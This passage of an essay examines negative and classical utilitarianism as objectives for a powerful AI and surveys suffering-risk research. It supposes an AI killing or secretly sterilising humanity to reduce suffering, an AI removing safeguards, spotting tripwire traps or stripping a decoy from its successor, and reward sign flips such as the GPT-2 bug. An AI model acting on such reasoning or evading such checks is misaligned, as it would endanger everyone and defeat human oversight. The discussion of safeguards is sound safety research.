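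Knutsson himself goes further. He thinks that there is no positive well-being, and reports that he has mainly felt relief even at what people consider the high points of life. If that were true of everyone, happiness would be zero in every option, H − S would equal −S, and the two theories would always agree. The classical theory would then have the same implication about destroying the world, so there would be no reason to prefer it. But someone who experiences joy as better than neutral has no reason to accept the premise, and Knutsson concedes that the dispute seems to end in fundamental judgements about how to classify experiences.

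### Good habits and rules

Utilitarians such as R. M. Hare have traditionally answered cases like these by arguing that people who calculate the consequences of everything usually do worse than people with good habits and firm moral rules. A good utilitarian would therefore develop a character that makes mass killing unthinkable.

Knutsson gives three reasons why this saves neither theory. The habits are only a means to the best results, so both theories still imply that killing everyone would be right if it had those results. The best habits also vary from person to person, and a president, dictator or corporate leader might do the most good by being prepared to kill in special circumstances. And if utilitarians should ever stop and calculate, they should surely do so when the stakes are this high. The last two reasons apply especially to a powerful AI, which might face such choices and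 could calculate more easily than any person.

Knutsson concludes that elimination arguments, as things stand, give no reason to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of classical utilitarianism. He expects the same result for prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Because this conclusion only compares the theories, it does not show that negative utilitarianism is true, or that either negative or classical utilitarianism would be a safe objective for a machine. Someone who is sure that killing everyone would be wrong can use the same arguments to reject both.

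### Why an attempt might make things worse

Defenders of negative utilitarianism often say that trying to kill everyone would, in practice, increase suffering. Knutsson lists several reasons. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, with nobody to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. Humans might also reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or spread less of it than another civilisation would. But extinction would also prevent humans from spreading suffering into space. Knutsson does not claim to settle whether extinction would increase or reduce suffering overall.

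These are weaker reasons to keep people alive when the agent is a machine. Most of them are reasons for someone to remain to watch over the Earth and help whoever is suffering, and a sufficiently capable AI could do that without us.

Knutsson considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level ability across a wide range of areas, one of the most feasible ways to cause human extinction. Unlike a war or a plague, however, an AGI could expand beyond Earth to gather resources for its goals and create vast numbers of sentient beings in the process. Someone who used it to end suffering might therefore increase suffering instead, which suggests that a negative utilitarian should not try. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that the motive, at least, is conceivable outside philosophy, since the people it describes as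 wishing for human extinction include some who want to end what they see as an endless cycle of unhappiness.

Suppose that in the invented example, a failed attempt at extinction causes 10,000 units of suffering. If the chance of failure is p, the expected suffering from an attempt is 10,000 × p, while relief leaves 5 units for certain. On the absolute form, an attempt is therefore worse than relief if p is greater than 1 in 2,000.

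This defence weakens as the system grows more reliable. With a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected suffering from trying is 1 unit, and the absolute form recommends the attempt. Knutsson accepts that someone might one day be confident enough in an AGI's values for such an act to become optimal on either theory. Greater ability could also make relief more effective. If relief left only half a unit of suffering, trying would be worse at any failure chance above 1 in 20,000, and if it left none, there would be nothing to gain from extinction. So the recommendation depends on whether the machine's ability to help people improves faster than its ability to kill them reliably, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either route in itself.

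Another of his defences is that people with unusual values have strong tactical reasons to compromise. They need allies, and they are more likely to achieve their main goals if they respect what others want. An AI would have the same reasons if it depended on people for electricity and repairs or faced rivals of similar strength, but not if nobody could stop it or usefully help it.

One argument that Knutsson presents could restrain even an all-powerful AI. It assumes a non-causal decision theory, on which an agent considers what its choice indicates about the choices of similar agents, as well as what the choice causes. A very large universe may contain many such agents with different values. An AI that kills everyone who disagrees with it should then expect more of them to act in ways it would deplore, perhaps by creating suffering on a large scale. The argument applies only to an AI that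 reasons in this way and believes that enough of these distant agents exist.

### Changing the theory

If the practical defences can fail, the remaining option is to change the theory. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, still counts only what is bad, but he recognises two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to rule oneself, and treats the frustration of either as equally bad. He considers a Big Red Button that would make humankind disappear instantly. A theory concerned only with suffering could make pressing it a duty. Under his theory, humankind may choose to go on despite the suffering, and people who disagree may end their own lives but nobody else's. He extends some of this protection to other animals because their instincts seem directed towards survival.

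Counting autonomy as a second value would not be enough to rule out extinction. Suppose painless extinction frustrated people's autonomy by 50 units. Relief, at 5 units, would now be better. But if relief were impossible, carrying on would involve 100 units of frustration and extinction 50, so extinction would again be the better option. To avoid this, Häyry does not sum frustrations when reducing some beings' frustration would increase that of others. He leaves those cases to a wider ethical inquiry. He acknowledges that this takes him outside standard utilitarianism.

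His treatment of future people is weaker. When he discusses parenthood, Häyry weighs the suffering of possible children against their parents' wishes, and finds a strong but provisional duty not to have children. He leaves these future people out when he discusses the button. If he included them, pressing it would create a conflict between their suffering and our autonomy, and he would have to refer that conflict to the inquiry instead of dismissing it. An AI that followed the theory would then spare us only if the inquiry came out in our favour, and Häyry leaves open how it should be decided.

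A flat prohibition on killing is simpler. The agent rules out every option that involves killing, then chooses the one with the least suffering. In the four-option example, this leaves carrying on and relief, and the agent chooses relief. A classical utilitarian who adopted the same rule would also choose relief, which scores 195 to carrying on's 50.

The prohibition on killing still allows other ways to empty the world. Suppose the AI could also relieve suffering and secretly make everyone infertile, leaving 50 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. This kills nobody, but under the absolute form it is better than relief alone, which leaves 5 units of suffering. The builders would therefore have to forbid secret sterilisation and any other routes to an empty world they could foresee. They would also have to decide what risk of death counts as killing, since almost any large project carries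 some risk.

### Extinction by superintelligence, and the charge against classical utilitarians

People who agree that mass murder is terrible can still disagree about extinction. Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone, with sound arguments and no pressure, to stop having children. Those who think extinction is bad only because of suffering and early death would see nothing to regret, while those who also care about the loss of future generations would see a tragedy. Derek Parfit thought the difference between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing all of it was far greater than the difference between peace and losing 99 per cent.

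Others, such as the anti-natalist philosopher David Benatar, think an empty world would be better than ours but reject violent ways of reaching it. Absolute negative utilitarianism does not rule out violence. If the superintelligence could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, that would be better under this theory than a gradual decline, which would leave a last generation to grow old and suffer.

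*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, uses the replacement argument against classical utilitarians at AI companies. It argues that if AIs can feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, impartial utilitarians should want AIs to have the resources. It cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise giving such AIs 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. It also reports the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

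The philosophical argument is sound and close to what Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth. The evidence about what people believe is much weaker. Critch's figure is one person's estimate, and someone can think AI is morally superior without being a utilitarian. The rest of the commentary's evidence is largely prominent employees' links to effective altruism, including shared housing. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but says the danger is that they might accept a risk of it.

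A classical utilitarian can reply that nobody knows whether AIs will feel anything. In the four-option example, killing and replacing everyone is worth 400 if the new beings are conscious and nothing if they are not, while relief is worth 195. Replacement is therefore better in expectation only if the chance that they are conscious exceeds about 49 per cent. This reply is weaker when the stakes are larger. If the new beings could enjoy a net million units, a chance of 1 in 5,000 would be enough. A better reply is that the universe has room for happy machines without anyone killing humans, so taking Earth too would add only a tiny fraction to the total happiness. A strict maximiser would still want that fraction, and would need another reason to spare Earth.

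AI Frontiers recommends a different theory, Eigenism, which weights each being's well-being by how closely connected it is to the person judging. Its author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blog post, objects that Eigenism can also favour replacement. The theory gives less weight to each copy of a person with many copies, so it could justify killing one of them to make way for a unique individual whose life is barely worth living. It could also justify replacing everyone on Earth with people more similar to oneself, even if they were less happy.

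## Research on preventing astronomical suffering from AI

Research on s-risks is a separate field that starts from the worry Knutsson raises, that an AGI meant to end suffering might create far more of it. Researchers in this field look for ways to make the worst futures unlikely whatever the AI's objective turns out to be, including an objective its builders got wrong, so their work does not require an AI that minimises suffering.

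### Sotala and Gloor's case

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, count something as an s-risk only if it could bring severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Suffering could reach this scale in space, where, by an estimate they cite, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those minds lived in agony, 10 trillion would be suffering, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. Such a future could count as an s-risk even if nearly everyone in it were happy.

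"Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) sets out three conditions for a risk to be worth working on. The outcome must be severe enough, it must have a reasonable probability, and there must be some way to make it less likely or less bad.

On the severity of suffering risks, Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilisation could meet a fate worse than extinction, just as a person can meet a fate worse than death. In one survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most rated being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to leave bed as worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor note that the patients were predicting how bad these conditions would be and had not necessarily experienced them, but laws permitting euthanasia also suggest that some fates are worse than death.

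On probability, they describe dangers that a superintelligence could prevent and others that it could cause. If nobody is in overall control, competition might favour miserable workers, should misery turn out to be productive, and better technology might let sadists torment conscious characters in games. A superintelligence with good values and enough power could stop both. One with bad or careless values could cause suffering in three ways:

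- **Suffering subroutines.** It builds worker robots or programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to steer behaviour.
- **Mind crime.** It runs simulations so detailed that the people or animals in them are conscious, and then mistreats or deletes them.
- **Flawed realisation.** Its values match ours except for a flaw that ruins the result. Some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth for fear of "lascivious" dreams, and an AI that learned its values from history might give such a fear too much weight.

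Even an AI with a classical utilitarian objective might build workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second that settling space is delayed. An AI that took this estimate literally would not delay settlement to design workers that feel no pain.

A person doesn't have to be a negative utilitarian to want to prevent astronomical suffering. A classical utilitarian counts suffering as a loss, a believer in rights objects to trapping a mind in torment, and a prioritarian wants to help whoever is worst off. They agree less when preventing suffering means giving up something else of value. A classical utilitarian would accept 10¹⁸ miserable lives if they were unavoidable in creating 10²⁰ lives as happy as those were miserable, while someone who thinks nothing can outweigh torture would not. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend looking for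 measures that reduce the risk of astronomical suffering without raising the risk of extinction, or that reduce the risk of extinction without raising the risk of astronomical suffering, since everyone can support those.

### Fail-safe measures

The third condition, that something can be done, depends largely on an idea from *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016). Gloor says a truly good future requires four things: the right people must build the first superintelligence, know how to give it values, have described the right values, and protect it from a range of errors that are hard to foresee. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be only 24 per cent. Gloor suggests that some people should work on "fail-safe" measures for the other 76 per cent of cases, so that an AI that escapes control causes less suffering than it otherwise would.

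One proposed safeguard is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. Another is a dummy goal for early experiments. It would be easy to program and useful for measuring progress, and it would lead to a tolerable world if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

Tobias Baumann's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* develops the idea into six research areas. He warns that many, perhaps all, may prove infeasible.

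| Area | What the measure would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant safety measures | Combine several safeguards, such as a detector that shuts the AI down and a rule that humans must approve any new sentient beings | The AI may have an incentive to remove them |
| Tripwires | Offer the AI a fake chance to gain by extortion or by causing suffering, and shut it down if it accepts | A superintelligence might recognise the trap |
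| Adversarial architectures | Use one AI to search for situations in which another would cause an s-risk | It works best if the searcher is the more capable of the two |
| Detecting and formalising suffering | Give the other safeguards something to measure | Nobody has a technical definition of suffering |
| Backup utility functions | Switch the AI to a cautious goal if its main goal fails | Someone has to define failure |
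| Benign test environments | Give an AI under test a goal that would do little harm if it escaped | The test must still be complex enough to measure its abilities |

Baumann also suggests adding a "never cause suffering" term to the AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. Unlike an AI told to minimise suffering, one that loses points only for suffering it causes gains nothing by wiping out people who are already suffering, though the term doesn't forbid killing them painlessly. Other rewards can still outweigh the penalty. If the AI loses a million points for each unit of suffering it causes, but a plan earns it two million points per unit, it will carry out the plan. Baumann accepts that when the other goals have no upper limit, only an infinitely strong term is reliable, which is the lexical priority that Ord criticised. He thinks the method is more promising if the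 other goals are bounded, much as Knutsson suggested capping the value of happiness.

### Is avoiding the worst easier?

Gloor argues that avoiding a few terrible outcomes should be easier than achieving one excellent one. That depends on how many routes lead to the terrible outcomes. If there are ten independent routes and researchers can block each with 95 per cent reliability, the chance of blocking all ten is only about 60 per cent. That is still far better than 24 per cent, but both figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

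*Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, separates agential s-risks, in which someone causes suffering on purpose, from incidental ones, in which suffering is a side effect, and natural ones, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Gloor's claim is most convincing for agential s-risks, because few objectives call for suffering and an AI's builders can try to keep well away from those that do. Many more objectives could cause suffering incidentally. Gloor himself says that without an explicit preference against suffering, an AI would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. To prevent that, the AI would have to recognise suffering in unfamiliar kinds of mind and either care about it or obey a rule about it, which is a good part of the original problem of giving an AI the right values.

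A modest backup goal could also be risky. Gloor argues that an AI whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip might cause more suffering than one designed to make as many as possible, because it would have plenty of resources to spare for simulations and defence, while the maximiser would need nearly all of its resources for paperclips. A backup goal would therefore have to be modest and also limit how much the AI does to achieve it.

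DiGiovanni favours cooperative AI, a more specific kind of work that aims to stop powerful AI systems from getting into destructive conflicts. He doubts that ordinary alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people intend, reliably reduces s-risks. Sotala and Gloor had recommended alignment research, arguing that most people don't want suffering. DiGiovanni replies that it could also give a sadistic ruler a more obedient tool, and that bringing an AI closer to human values could make one particular accident more likely.

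### The near-miss problem

That accident is a near miss, in which builders get an AI's values almost right and the remaining error is disastrous. The simplest case is a wrong sign:

1. The builders want an AI to reduce suffering, so they give it an objective in which suffering, S, counts as bad.
2. To pursue this, the AI has to identify suffering and rank futures by how much of it they contain.
3. A programming mistake or a hardware fault turns minus into plus.
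4. The AI now uses the same knowledge and skill to produce as much suffering as it can.

The result depends on what the objective mentioned.

| Intended objective | After the sign error | What the AI then seeks |
|---|---|---|
| −S (negative utilitarianism) | S | As much suffering as possible |
| H − S (classical utilitarianism) | S − H | As much suffering as possible, and no happiness |
| H (happiness alone) | −H | A world without happiness, which may be an empty one |
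| Number of paperclips | −(number of paperclips) | A world without paperclips |

The last two AIs might kill everyone or cause suffering as a side effect, but neither would have suffering as a goal. Classical utilitarianism offers no protection, because its worst possible world contains as much suffering as negative utilitarianism's.

Even a very small chance of a sign error could outweigh the benefits of giving an AI the objective of minimizing suffering. Suppose that without any objective about suffering, the future would contain a millionth of the suffering that an AI could produce if it tried. An AI that worked as intended could remove at most that millionth, while one with the wrong sign would produce the whole amount. Giving the AI the objective would then increase expected suffering if the chance of a sign error were above roughly one in a million.

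In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the design of an AGI should be far from any design that would lead to a hyperexistential catastrophe. He uses this term for a fate worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that maximises human values, V, breaks this rule because it is one minus sign away from an AI that maximises −V. Its goal would also show any blackmailer which threat would work best. Sotala and Gloor raise the same difficulty about a backup goal of reducing suffering, since rival AIs could create suffering to force concessions.

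Yudkowsky considers a decoy in which the builders tell the AI that the worst possible event is for someone to write a certain meaningless code on paper, so that an AI with the sign of its goals reversed would fill the universe with harmless paper. He rejects this version because the AI would see that the decoy was the only reason anyone would produce such paper, and would remove the decoy when designing its successor. He prefers to build an AI for limited tasks that has no complete description of human values, and particularly no description of what people consider worse than death. If such an AI learned from examples labelled by people, they could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad".

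This solution conflicts with any plan to make an AI prioritize preventing severe suffering, since the AI would have to distinguish severe suffering from other bad things. It also poses a smaller problem for Baumann's detectors. If a detector can only switch the AI off, a sign error makes it stop harmless actions and allow harmful ones, but doesn't give the AI a reason to seek suffering. A suffering detector is therefore safer as an off switch than as part of an objective.

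### Sign errors in real training

A sign error has already happened on a small scale. In 2019, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* described training a version of the GPT-2 language model on people's judgements of its text. The training was meant to increase r − βD, where r is the reward, which was higher for text people preferred, D is how far the model had drifted from natural language, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model was pushed towards −r while staying close to natural language. It wrote fluent text of the kind it should have avoided, which they call "maximally bad output".

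A commenter in an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, argues that we can infer little about AGI from the GPT-2 episode. He says that GPT-2 was a flawed experimental system whose output was nowhere near as bad as possible, and that people who think about building AGI already plan for errors of this kind. The first point is fair, because GPT-2 could only write text. But the episode does show that a system can remain competent after its objective is reversed, which might have seemed the least likely part of the near-miss story.

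Companies train today's models on large amounts of text and then adjust them, often using a second model, the reward model, that scores their answers, rather than writing in a formula for human values. Bad data can in effect flip the reward model's sign, so that it prefers harmful answers, even if the code has no bugs. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject area, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. The reward model's preferences also reversed in seven areas that the data did not cover, and the reversal was more complete than when the researchers used the same data on the underlying language model.

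This makes reversed training a realistic fault, but the result was far from an AI that maximises suffering. The reward model scored harmful answers above harmless ones, and a developer who read a few of the resulting model's replies would notice. A reversal would be much more dangerous if it appeared only in rare situations, or if the system could act on a large scale before anyone checked it. Yudkowsky's remedy is also harder to apply now, because training on human writing gives a model information about torture and what people fear most. Developers can still keep that information out of the model's objective.

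### Futures that most people could support

In his reply to Metzinger, Gloor gives three criteria for a future with advanced AI that people who put suffering first should support:

1. It is cooperative, with the broadest possible support.
2. It contains comparatively little suffering.
3. The plans for reaching it include safeguards against catastrophic failure.

The first criterion probably rules out universal anti-natalism, because most people want humanity to continue and would fight a plan to end it. It allows Metzinger's Scenario 2, in which technology removes suffering from us or our descendants, provided that people with many different values would like the result. Gloor deliberately says "comparatively little" suffering. If some people's utopia includes rock climbing, with some fear and aching muscles, he thinks it would be very uncooperative to object. That utopia should be compared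 with the other likely futures, some of which contain astronomical suffering. He expects suffering reducers to gain most from the third criterion, since a failed attempt at utopia can leave things worse than if nobody had tried.

Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if we knew more and had longer to think, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. The philosopher Adrià Moret's version, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, includes every sentient being, so the AI would also work out what pigs, wild birds and any conscious programs would want. He compares leaving them out to extrapolating only the wishes of men, or of the AI company's chief executive. Those people might care about everyone else, but nobody excluded would accept the gamble. Humans' treatment of farm animals suggests that the gamble is worse for animals than for excluded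 humans.

Under Moret's rule, future beings get a say only once they exist. If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after its actions, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those. The rule prevents this, but its drawback is that the victims of a cruel simulation would get a say only after the simulation had begun. Gloor's objection that there are many ways to extrapolate a person's values applies even more strongly to a squirrel's.

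Neither proposal makes minimising suffering the AI's sole objective. Gloor gives suffering reducers a large share in a compromise, while Moret gives sufferers a share and expects their wish to escape agony to count very heavily. Moret doubts that trying to implement his proposal would be best in practice, because it could provoke a backlash from people who want only humans to count, and because an AI that understood the interests of all sentient beings would do more harm if the sign of its objective were reversed.

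### Governance proposals in 2026

Two recent proposals apply the same concern to laws and institutions. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, divide the risks of AI-driven suffering into three categories:

- **Human misuse of AI**, such as repressive surveillance, or more efficient factory farming.
- **Uncontrolled misaligned AI**, which might exploit people as resources or hurt them to make them comply.
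- **Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values**, which might do what our societies now do on a far larger scale, including their cruelty to animals.

They pay most attention to the third. An AI that faithfully adopted today's values could make today's moral blind spots permanent, so technical alignment alone would not be enough. They ask policymakers and developers to prioritise preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values.

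The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a field of research on whether existing policy ideas, such as better monitoring of AI systems, also reduce suffering, and how to change those that don't. Researchers would choose problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are.

Neither the Center for Reducing Suffering nor Leighton and Veldran call for an AI whose only objective is to minimise suffering. The Center says its focus on suffering is not necessarily exclusive, and Leighton and Veldran list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers of misaligned AI. David Pearce has long campaigned to abolish suffering through biotechnology, but in *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (2026) he calls a superintelligence with that mission a potential existential risk.

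### The charge of speculation

Much of this research concerns hypothetical minds in places nobody has visited. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that debates over robot rights can draw attention away from people whom biased algorithms are already harming, and the same criticism applies to this research. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AIs cannot suffer. If that is right, suffering subroutines and conscious characters in simulations are impossible.

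Other researchers disagree. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) repeats Metzinger's warning that conscious AI systems, copied and run at high speed, could cause an explosion of artificial suffering. It also reports his more hopeful point that suffering requires several conditions at once, so engineers who could reliably avoid any one of them would remove the risk. Research on how to do this is useful to both sides while the question is open. Some s-risks, such as spreading wild animals to other planets, could occur without artificial minds.

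DiGiovanni concedes that there is no direct evidence for s-risks, that most agents have little reason to want suffering, and that the worst cases seem much less likely than human extinction. He replies that technology has already multiplied suffering without anyone wanting it. Farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. This precedent supports worrying about incidental suffering, but gives little support to the more exotic scenarios, such as AIs torturing simulated minds to blackmail one another. The case for worrying about those depends on multiplying an enormous harm by a probability that nobody can estimate.

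Another objection is that we can't foresee how our actions will affect the distant future. DiGiovanni answers that we may not need to if some near-term event, such as the first AI that can make its own goals permanent, would fix conditions for a very long time. We would then need to predict only what influences that event, though he admits it may be hard to tell which lasting conditions are dangerous. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* adds that a few altruists may have little influence over a technology driven by economic and strategic competition. It suggests giving AI serious attention without neglecting other work, and favouring work that would be useful in many possible futures, such as building the field and studying artificial suffering.
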